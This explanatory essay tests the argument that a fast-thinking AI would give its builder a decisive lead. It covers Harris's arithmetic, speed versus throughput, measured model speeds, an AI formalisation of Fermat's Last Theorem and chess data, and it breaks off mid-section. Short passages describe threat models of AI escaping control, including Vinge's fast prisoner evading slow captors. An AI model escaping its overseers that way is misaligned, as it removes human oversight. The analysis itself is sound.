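# Would a fast-thinking AI outpace humanity, and is AI development a race to own the future? How to test the argument

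## The argument and the claims it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on electronic circuits, which switch far faster than nerve cells fire. Some writers conclude from this that a machine that thought as people think, only much faster, would get through centuries of research in weeks, and that whoever built it first would own the future. A second argument often follows, which is that nobody can stop the development of such machines, so one's own country should build them first.

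The argument dates partly to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" once people had built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. The idea of a race has since reached government, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rachel Lomasky, in *America's AI Race*, denies that the contest is winner-take-all.

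### Harris's two sums

The best-known statement of the argument is a 2016 TED talk by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has had more than five million views. Harris asks his audience to imagine an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He says that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so this machine should think about a million times faster than its builders. In a week, he says, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. He later asks how the Russians or the Chinese would react to news that a Silicon Valley company was about to switch on such a machine. He says that being six months ahead would mean being 500,000 years ahead, "at a minimum".

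Harris gets both figures by multiplying calendar time by one million. A week becomes a million weeks, or about 19,200 years at 52.2 weeks to the year, which Harris rounds up to 20,000. Half a year becomes 500,000 years. Harris includes no figure for how much discovery a year of thinking yields, how long an experiment takes, or what the rival does in the meantime.

This gives a quick check for any claim of the kind. Divide the years claimed by the calendar time. If the answer is exactly the assumed speed of the machine, the speaker has multiplied and done nothing else. The answers also move a great deal with the speed that goes in:

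| Speed compared with a person | One week of running | Six months of running |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 5 years |
| 100 times | about 2 years | 50 years |
| 10,000 times | about 190 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | about 19,000 years | 500,000 years |

All of these speeds have serious advocates. The figure of a million comes from Harris. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, use 10,000 as an illustration in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected AIs doing research to work at 10 and then 100 times human speed in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does knowledge work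 at least as well as people do.

Harris also changes the unit between his two sums. He counts the week as 20,000 years "of human-level intellectual work", but says the six-month lead puts its owner 500,000 years "ahead". Years of work measure the effort put into research, which doesn't convert at a fixed rate into a lead over somebody else. A chemist who has spent ten years on a problem is not necessarily nine years ahead of one who has spent a year on it.

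A year before the talk, Harris's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015) already included the million-fold speed and the 20,000 years. It also called the situation winner-take-all, but on the grounds that the machine could wage war, on the ground or in computer networks, "with unprecedented power". The talk kept that reason and added the half-million-year calculation. A reader who rejects the calculation therefore still has to answer the earlier reason, which concerns what the machine can do, regardless of how fast it thinks.

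### Speed, throughput, capability and lead

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, "faster", for several different things.

Serial speed is how fast one mind, or one copy of an AI model, takes steps that each depend on the one before. Knitting a sleeve is serial work because each row is built on the row below it, so only a faster knitter, not more knitters, can finish it sooner.

Throughput is how much work all the copies together do in a given time. A supermarket that opens ten tills instead of one serves ten times as many customers an hour, though no cashier scans any faster.

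A system's capability is the set of tasks it can do given enough time, and how well it can do them. For example, someone who cannot tell one pitch from another cannot tune a piano by ear, however much time they have.

A lead is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. If two walkers follow the same path, and one crosses a bridge at noon and the other at 12:20, the first has a lead of twenty minutes, whatever the distance between them.

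Harris's example of an AI running for a week shows why speed and throughput need separate names. In a week, one mind at a million times human speed does about 19,000 years of work, and so do a million researchers at ordinary speed. But only the single fast mind could finish a line of thought that takes a person ten years, because each researcher has had just seven days. The fast mind's 19,000 years are called subjective time, which is counted in a mind's own steps of thought instead of by the clock. With real hardware, operators can exchange some speed for throughput, or the reverse. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that by running "only" a million copies of an automated researcher, and accepting some loss of efficiency, a company could raise each copy from about 5 to about 100 times human speed.

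The example of the walkers also applies to Harris's other calculation. Suppose the walker in front starts running once he has crossed the bridge. The distance between the two grows at once, but the second walker still reaches the bridge twenty minutes after the first. If he also runs after crossing, he stays twenty minutes behind for the rest of the day. Harris's six months correspond to the twenty minutes, and his 500,000 years to the distance. Harris gives no reason to think that a follower who reached the same machine six months later could not progress just as fast. An argument for permanent control needs such a reason, for instance that the leader would use the six months to block the follower.

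### Seven claims

Harris tells doubters that they must find fault with one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. One can accept all three and still reject both of his calculations. The assumptions bear on whether superintelligence will eventually arrive, and Harris adds that the rate of progress doesn't affect this. They don't cover how fast research would go afterwards or how long anyone would stay ahead.

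Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and sceptic, gave a more detailed list in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), which identified six premises behind Bostrom's case that AI could escape control. Two matter here: that an artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics, and that it would redesign itself repeatedly. Cegłowski pointed out that the time-scale premise depends on another, that the redesigned mind could start work without relearning everything at a human pace. He was addressing the claim that a machine would take over, so his list doesn't include rivals or governments. The race argument requires both, and it depends on seven claims.

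| | Claim | About | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI thinks much faster than people | Machines | Circuits switch quickly, but each step of thought takes a great many switchings |
| 2 | A faster mind achieves more | Machines | The problem calls for an ability that extra time does not supply |
| 3 | Faster thought means faster progress | The world | Experiments, medical trials and factories keep their own pace |
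| 4 | AI research speeds itself up | Machines | Each improvement is harder to find than the last, or computing power runs short |
| 5 | A lead lasts and gives control | The world | Rivals copy or steal the work, or the lead brings no power over them |
| 6 | Nobody can stop AI development | Politics | Governments agree on limits and find ways to check them |
| 7 | So one's own country should build it first | Politics | Racing adds more danger than winning removes |

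Sorting the claims matters because each kind needs different evidence. Researchers can test claims about machines directly, by timing people and AI models on the same task. Testing claims about the world requires economics and the history of technology, and testing claims about politics requires the record of what states and companies have done under pressure. The last line of the table is also a recommendation, so facts alone cannot establish it. It depends on a judgment about which dangers a country may accept, and on whose behalf.

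The recommendation loses its support if any one of the six claims above it fails. If a reader thinks each claim is 90 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the method is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument into enough steps. The recommendation could also be right even if one of the claims fails. For example, a country might want to build AI early for commercial reasons, even if AI never outpaced people.

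Most of the claims also have stronger and weaker versions, which can lead to different conclusions. The clearest example comes from Aschenbrenner, who himself believes in the race. He imagines a research effort a million times larger than today's, the same figure Harris uses, but says it would not make research a million times faster, because the AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. He expects research to go about ten times faster. At that rate, Harris's six months would be worth five years, which is still a formidable advantage but 100,000 times smaller than the one Harris describes.

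Some people switch between versions of the argument without noticing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that when someone raises the dangers of AI, these people reply that it is just another technology, but when someone proposes a delay, they reply that China would win. Alexander points out that nobody "won" electricity or the motor car in a way that changed the balance of power. He argues that coming first would matter that much only if AI improved itself so abruptly that a country could go to bed six months behind its rival and wake up facing starships. He doubts this would happen, because computing power is often the limit. The claim that a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI research speeds itself up, and anyone who drops the claim about research needs another reason to think a lead would last.

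### The same premises as warning and as call to arms

Harris uses the argument to frighten people. He accepts that there is "no brake to pull" and that humanity will inevitably build superintelligent machines, so he grants the first six claims in some form, but he does not conclude that America should hurry. He wants something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build the machine in line with human interests. He worries that companies and governments that believe the winner takes the world will do whatever is easiest first, and building the machine is probably easier than making it safe. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, an account for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, Tucker Davey (2016) added that a government that feared losing might attack whoever was about to win.

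Aschenbrenner starts from much the same premises but gives the opposite advice. He writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that "the United States must win". He calls the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break out of it. But he also fears AI itself, and he wants the lead partly to allow time for safety work. He thinks developers might have to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure their systems are safe. A two-year lead would let them do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short. He and Harris disagree mainly about what rival governments would do, and measuring how fast an AI thinks will not settle that. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment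 fund based on his thesis, which does not refute him but is a reason to check his premises independently.

Other versions drop the arithmetic. In *2028* (2026), the AI company Anthropic calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and says there is little time to set the terms of the competition. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites that line as part of an industry campaign for favourable policy. These versions give no speed multiple to check and depend mostly on the claim that a lead lasts, so that is the claim to test first. The research group Forethought draws a third kind of advice from rapid acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which urges people to prepare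 early because events would move faster than human institutions can deliberate.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has taken two positions on the argument within a year. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported his warning about a rival only six months behind, the same interval that Harris chose. Schmidt fears that past a certain level of AI, progress would become so steep that the rival could never catch up and would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres. He said this at an exposition on American competitiveness, hosted by a non-profit that he co-founded and largely funds. That December, in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, he urged the country to compete on all fronts and named as its greatest risk "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era", because China might put AI to wider use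 in its economy. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier warning, because if the first country past the threshold could never be caught, it could not lose its lead to China in this way.

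## How much faster does an AI think than a person?

Testing the claim that AI thinks much faster than people requires a speed multiple, which is how many times faster an AI finishes a task than a skilled person doing the same task to the same quality. Harris based his figure of a million on a comparison of hardware, without timing anyone. This shortcut is common, and it gives a far higher figure than any obtained by timing people and models.

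### Neurons and clock ticks

Bostrom made the best-known hardware comparison. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion clock ticks a second, so the processor is ten million times faster. The ratio depends on the figures chosen. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) uses 1 to 100 firings a second and 1 billion ticks a second, which gives a ratio between ten million and a billion.

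Erdil objects that a chip finishes nothing useful in one tick. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI. It ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but it needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next nearest. A language model works mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. With all delays included, even the smallest of these multiplications takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. Small multiplications also leave most of the chip idle, and one large enough to keep it busy takes about 100 microseconds.

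From there Erdil works out how fast a model can write. Models write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, a typical large model passes its numbers through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to wait for the one before:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

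The clock ticks 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds. When a person speaks two or three words a second, each neuron can fire at most 100 times per word. The ratio of the two frequencies would measure how much faster an AI thinks only if a word took as many ticks as firings, but it takes several hundred thousand times as many ticks. One reader of the post objected that a single firing isn't a unit of thought either. Erdil agreed and said this was a reason to drop the comparison. Anyone who compares the frequencies without saying how many ticks or firings a thought requires makes the same mistake.

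### How fast models write in 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is for the chips and models of early 2024, but ordinary service has changed surprisingly little since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes 45 to 49 tokens a second according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a set of test results from the independent company Artificial Analysis. The company measured up to 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, writes up to 30 per cent faster, which would be about 90 tokens a second at most.

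Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode at up to 2.5 times the normal rate. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports 84 tokens a second for the fast version of Astra, based on live traffic.

The large jump came from a different kind of chip. A GPU keeps most of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) in separate memory and fetches them again for each token. Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer and puts very fast memory on it, which removes most of the time spent fetching. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips for a small group of customers, at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. At 750 tokens a second, each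 token takes 1.3 milliseconds. If the model does 200 multiplications one after another for each token, each multiplication has less than 7 microseconds, compared with the 100 that Erdil allowed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reported that in May 2026 Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, reached 981 tokens a second on the same hardware.

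Erdil's figure of 50 is still fair for standard service but too low for the maximum speed, which rose about fifteenfold in under three years. A fast typist writes perhaps one word a second. By that measure, a frontier model is now roughly 35 to 560 times faster than a person, depending on the service.

### What speed costs

A GPU can produce tokens for many other users during the 20 milliseconds it spends on one user's token. Serving more users at once lowers the cost of each token but makes each user wait longer for it. Chips with fast memory reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* says these chips let an operator either serve more people at a premium speed or serve a few at a speed GPUs cannot reach, for a higher price.

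The extra charge for a faster AI is falling. In February 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster cost six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). By November, the same speedup on Fable 5.2 cost twice the normal price, at $80 per million tokens of output instead of $40. Anthropic recommends the fast mode for live work, where a person is waiting, and the standard mode for long tasks that the model does alone. An AI doing research for days falls into the second group, so its owner has little commercial reason to buy speed, though a laboratory that believed it was in a race might well pay for it anyway.

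A smaller model generates tokens faster because it has less to calculate for each one, but the quality of its output can be lower. A reported speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model reached it. OpenAI built a smaller model for programmers to get past 1,000 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about an eighth of Kimi K2.6's parameters, ran at 3,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025). Better chips speed up models of every size, as Ultrafast did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the smaller model is still faster on any given chip.

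A user can also trade speed for quality within a single model by choosing how long it works before it answers. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five of its effort settings on the same set of tasks:

| Effort setting | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 49 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 46 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 48 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 47 |
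| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 45 |

The model writes at nearly the same speed at every setting, but it takes six times as long per task at the maximum setting as at the low one because it writes more. Over the whole test, Artificial Analysis counted 54.3 million output tokens at the maximum setting and 10.3 million at the low one. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens at both settings.

### Could special hardware reach a million?

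An engineer who works on AI chips accepted Erdil's account of GPUs but replied that AI doesn't have to run on them. The brain has separate physical wiring for each connection, and all of it works at once. A chip could do the same with one multiplying unit for each of a model's parameters. An H100, the GPU that followed the A100, has the equivalent of about 564,000 such units, so a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that this model would run one to two million times faster than a brain whose parts work at one or two thousand steps a second.

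Erdil answered that the hardware's size would limit its speed. A network on the scale of the brain might need 10<sup>15</sup> multiplying units, and a chip holding them would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer replied that designers would split the network over about 10,000 optically linked chips, each with its own fast clock. Erdil responded that signals would still take time to travel between chips, which would delay each token just as a slower clock would.

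Another reader expected that if someone learned to run the brain's calculations in silicon, the calculations would run many orders of magnitude faster than they do in the brain. The reader reasoned that a processor gives off roughly 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain does, and that designers can usually turn extra power into extra speed.

These arguments make a very fast machine physically plausible, and Cerebras has since shown how much a change of design can increase speed. But the arguments don't establish that a machine could think a million times faster than a person. The engineer conceded that companies would not build such hardware soon, because the same silicon earns more when many slower users share it. Anyone whose forecast relies on a million-fold speedup should therefore specify the hardware and its price, as the engineer began to do.

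### Choosing a yardstick

Clock rate is a bad measure of thinking speed for the reasons Erdil gives. Words per second is better because it at least measures something the model produces, but people do most of their thinking without typing, and models often write a great deal to get a small result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timings on a test of computer use in which Astra took about 40 minutes a task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6 per cent against 65.7. It produces tokens slightly more slowly than Sol, but it finished sooner because it needed fewer of them.

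Erdil prefers to compare speeds by counting arithmetic operations. He estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the capacity of one H100, and concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. A critic replied that this figure describes the brain's internal activity, and that a machine might reach the same answers with far less calculation. Counting operations also measures throughput, so it cannot show how soon any one copy of a model will finish a task.

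Measuring the time to finish a whole task at equal quality avoids these problems, because it includes wasted words, wrong turns and time spent looking things up. It also shows when the result arrives, which is what matters in research, and it gives much lower figures for AI's speed advantage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete. METR attributes this largely to the agents taking fewer steps, for example by writing a program in one go.

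METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes how hard a task a model can complete. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model may need ten minutes for them or all day, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read the horizon as the model's own working time.

The phrase "tasks they complete" also needs care, because an AI's speed advantage shrinks when people have to redo its failed work. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, reports an OpenAI test on office work from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals 70.9 per cent of the time, at 11 times their speed. In the other 29.1 per cent the professional did better, so getting equal quality would mean having a person redo the job. If a job takes a person 110 minutes, the model takes 10, and redoing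 the failures adds an average of 29.1 per cent of 110, or 32 minutes. The total is 42 minutes, so the model is 2.6 times faster instead of 11, not counting the time needed to find the bad answers. Newer models fail less often and would do better on this calculation, but it should still include their failures.

The multiple also varies with the task. Computers multiply whole numbers more than ten billion times faster than people, by Erdil's estimate, while a language model at 50 tokens a second wrote only about twenty times faster. METR has found that agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If only one side can do a task, no multiple can be calculated. The most informative comparison uses the hardest tasks that both can do.

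One of Erdil's critics thought this far too cautious, because whenever machines have learned to do something, they have done it far faster than people. Erdil called that nearly a tautology, since people say a machine can play chess or Go only once it beats strong players in normal playing time. A program that needed a month per move would not count. He said that chess programs from 1997, running on a home computer, could match the best humans if they had vastly longer to think. Another reader doubted this, arguing that extra time helped human players more. Erdil did concede to the first critic that machines tend to go quickly from much slower than people to much faster. A speed multiple measured today may therefore be out of date in a year or two.

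### A worked example: Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of AI agents put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company ran the agents on an internal model about as capable as Fable 5.1, and that the agents wrote about six billion tokens. The run took about eleven days, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician has a five-year grant to do the same job.

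Calendar time and working hours are both legitimate ways to make this comparison. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, but someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year works only 9,200 of them. The agents worked around the clock, so they worked 264 hours in eleven days. The calendar figure already includes the machine's freedom from sleep and weekends, so multiplying it by another four or five "because AI never rests" counts that advantage twice. The calculations below assume that each copy writes 67 tokens a second, or about 50 words, which is the speed Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* gives for Fable 5.1.

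| Yardstick | AI | Person | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2 billion ticks a second | 200 firings a second | 10,000,000 |
| Words, one copy | 50 a second | 1 a second | 50 |
| Words, all copies | 4,700 a second | 1 a second | 4,700 |
| Whole task, by the calendar | 11 days | 5 years | 166 |
| Whole task, by hours worked | 264 hours | 9,200 hours | 35 |

Even the last two rows are rough. The grant gives only a planned duration, and the mathematician might have finished earlier or later, with or without help. The eleven days exclude the time people spent building Prove2Me, the software that organised the work. The proofs are equally correct, since Lean accepts only correct proofs, but the agents' version runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. The mathematician told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from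 the result, but a good deal about what formalisation can now do.

The table also compares many copies of the AI with one person. At 67 tokens a second, a single copy would need about 24,900 hours, or 2.8 years of nonstop writing, to produce six billion tokens. That is more than half the length of the five-year grant, and more working hours than the mathematician would need. A copy writes fifty times as fast as a person, but this advantage disappears because the agents wrote more than a hundred times as much as a person could type in 9,200 hours. Most of the 166-fold speedup came from running about 94 copies at once.

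### Why many copies are not one fast mind

The crowd succeeded because the job was easy to divide into parts. DAPLab (2026), the research group whose members helped build Prove2Me, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems leading to the result. The software kept a tree showing which theorem depended on which, so that agents could prove many at once.

Other work has longer chains of steps that each need the result of the one before. Suppose such a chain makes up one tenth of a project. A thousand copies can share the other nine tenths, but they still have to wait for the chain, so the project takes just over a tenth of the time. A single mind running a thousand times faster would also speed up the chain, so it would finish the project in a thousandth of the time.

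Operators can add copies of an AI much more easily than they can make each copy think faster. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies for eight days to write a working operating system. That comes to about 22 years of agent time, but no copy had more than eight days to follow a line of thought. OpenAI's Ultrafast customers could buy at most a 14-fold increase in serial speed, which would fit about sixteen weeks of thinking into eight days.

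The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed an existing proof. Andrew Wiles found that proof after working largely alone for about seven years. Nobody could have divided his work into 29,500 theorems at the start, because nobody yet knew which theorems the proof would need. A hundred copies of an AI could have tried a hundred approaches at the same time, but the one that worked would still have taken as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

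## Does thinking faster make a mind more capable?

A speed multiple compares an AI with a person on work that both can do. But for 20,000 years of machine thinking to yield centuries of discovery, as Harris argues, the extra time must also bring results that the same mind could not reach in a week at human speed. Critics often dispute this step, replying that speed is not the same as ability.

### The fast-thinking dog

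In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge illustrated the objection by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours. The dog would presumably still know no algebra, because lack of time was not what kept it from learning any.

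Vinge used the dog to distinguish "weak superhumanity" from "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind has human ability but runs faster, which Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. A strongly superhuman mind is better than ours in ways that more speed doesn't provide. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he thought the difference was profound and that many speculations about superintelligence had considered only the weak kind.

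Vinge still thought the weak kind could be dangerous. He believed speed would do nothing for a dog but could make a mind like ours very hard to contain. In the same passage, he imagines a prisoner locked in a house, with little access to outside data, whose captors think a million times more slowly. Vinge has "little doubt" that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of his own time. If it took him five years, the captors would have had less than three minutes to notice.

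In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against the idea that a machine able to redesign itself would become more intelligent at an exponential rate. His "fast thinking dog" argument is that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and that it is not at all clear a higher clock speed could replace them.

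Walsh still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he agreed that faster computers would help people build them. His argument shows that for some minds and some tasks, speed isn't enough. It would defeat the claim about AI only if the AI were as incapable of scientific research as a dog is of chess.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considered what would happen to software minds living in a virtual world if their computers became faster.

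If the computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants make the same decisions in the same order and cannot tell that anything has changed. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down, but the people in it look no less intelligent.

If the world speeds up but the minds don't, the effect is the same as slowing the minds down. Each mind receives more information per decision, so it makes better-informed decisions, as long as it has the computing power to take the information in. Hutter compares this to speeding up very slow colleagues, which would let someone get more done without thinking any faster.

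The race argument concerns a fast mind in a world that keeps its usual pace. Such a mind can reason longer about each thing it observes, so Hutter expects it to make better decisions. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own time. If a thermometer gives one reading a minute, a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours gets about one reading per week of its own time. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. A card player, for example, can't find out what a face-down card is just by thinking about it for longer.

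Speed also helps less when there is little left to improve. In tic-tac-toe, a player who knows the best strategy never loses, so a faster opponent has no advantage. A program could also play chess perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game, but no computer could finish that calculation, so a faster chess program can still get better. Hutter asks whether people are closer to the tic-tac-toe player or the chess player. If intelligence has an upper limit and we are near it, very fast minds would differ from us only in speed and information, and we could understand a recording of them played in slow motion. He doubts that we are near the limit but says he cannot rule it out.

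How much a mind gains from speed also depends on its method. Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. In simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning, some of these algorithms would find the best possible answer if they had unlimited time. For example, a program that tries one delivery route after another will eventually find the shortest. In more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, anytime algorithms tend to level off below the best answer. If a program estimates house prices from floor area alone, running it longer will never make it account for a leaking roof.

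Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. This counts against both Harris and the slogan that speed is not ability. Most real work has a deadline, and a mind that would take a year to find the right answer can't help someone who needs it by Friday unless it runs faster.

Walsh adds that the work some problems require grows so quickly with their size that even an enormous gain in speed achieves little. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. The work grows even faster for a machine that checks every possible order of a list of deliveries. If it can manage 15 deliveries in a day, a million-fold speedup would let it manage only 19. For some problems, called undecidable, no procedure gives the right answer in every case at any speed. Walsh acknowledges that much of this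 theory concerns worst cases and that in practice programs use shortcuts that often find good answers, but finding a better shortcut is an improvement in capability rather than speed.

### A mind that starts at human level

The main reply to Vinge and Walsh is that the dog is the wrong comparison, because Harris assumed a machine that already matches a team of researchers at a leading university. Such researchers make discoveries over time, so giving them more time should produce more discoveries.

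Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a human brain closely enough to think as its owner does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of one. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are consistent, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal about four and a half years of human thinking. Bostrom adds that the emulation would watch a dropped teacup fall for "several hours". At 10,000 times human speed, a fall from one metre would seem to last only about 75 minutes, but the emulation would still have a long time to think with almost nothing new to see.

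In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined an economy of emulations, which he calls "ems". He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. The dog argument, as Vinge and Walsh stated it, doesn't apply to such ems, because each would have every ability of the person it was copied from. At Hanson's typical speed, the seven years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem would take about two and a half days.

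A sped-up person may not be able to keep having new ideas. Hanson argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so after a few centuries of subjective time an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, three centuries take less than four months. At a million times, they take about two and a half hours, so Harris's week would span some 64 successive careers. Vinge likewise thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

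These are conjectures, since nobody has lived that long. The owner of the machine could also replace a tired em with a fresh copy, but the new copy would have to spend part of its own useful life learning what the old one had found out.

Speeding up an em would also leave it with the same kind of mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, explains that he distinguishes speed from quality. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but it isn't necessarily faster at the things people can do. Bostrom calls the tasks a mind can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building another mind. Fast minds and better minds differ in direct reach, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same, because either could eventually create the other.

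Hanson's assumptions make this harder for ems. He supposes engineers will copy brains well before they understand them, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. A fast em would then have to create a better mind through ordinary AI research, and its success would depend on how difficult that research is.

Unlike a dog, a person with pencil and paper can follow any procedure that a computer can, one step at a time. This seems to support Bostrom, because a fast enough person could in principle work out by hand the answers of a much cleverer machine. But producing one token by hand from a model with 175 billion parameters would take about 350 billion additions and multiplications. At ten seconds for each, a person would need about 110,000 years. Someone thinking a million times faster would still need 40 days for each token, and somebody else would have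 to design the cleverer machine first.

The reply also depends on the AI being like an emulation, and the language models of 2026 aren't copies of anyone's brain. An emulation of a good chemist would have all the chemist's abilities, whereas a language model may do better than the chemist at one part of the job and fail completely at another. Researchers therefore have to measure whether more thinking time helps such a model separately for each kind of task.

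### What thinking time is worth in chess

Chess provides some of the best measurements, because programs can play thousands of games in which only the thinking time differs. Elo points measure a player's strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 200 points above can expect 76 per cent.

*Useful data*, a page of test results for the open-source chess program Stockfish, describes a match between two copies of the program. One had a minute for each game and the other had eight minutes, with a little extra for each move. The copy with eight minutes won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a difference of 218 Elo, or about 73 for each doubling of time. Two other matches together suggest that having eight times as long added about 390 Elo when the basic allowance was only ten seconds. Extra time evidently helps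 a program more when it has very little to begin with.

The page also compares serial speed with throughput. Running Stockfish on eight processor threads raised its rating by 179 Elo, which is 82 per cent of the gain from giving it eight times as long. The threads achieve this because they can explore different lines of play at the same time. Chess analysis divides up well in this way, unlike the search for a new proof.

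In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network by having it play against itself for two and a half days. He then varied how many times it searched ahead before each move and rated it from 100-game matches against Stockfish.

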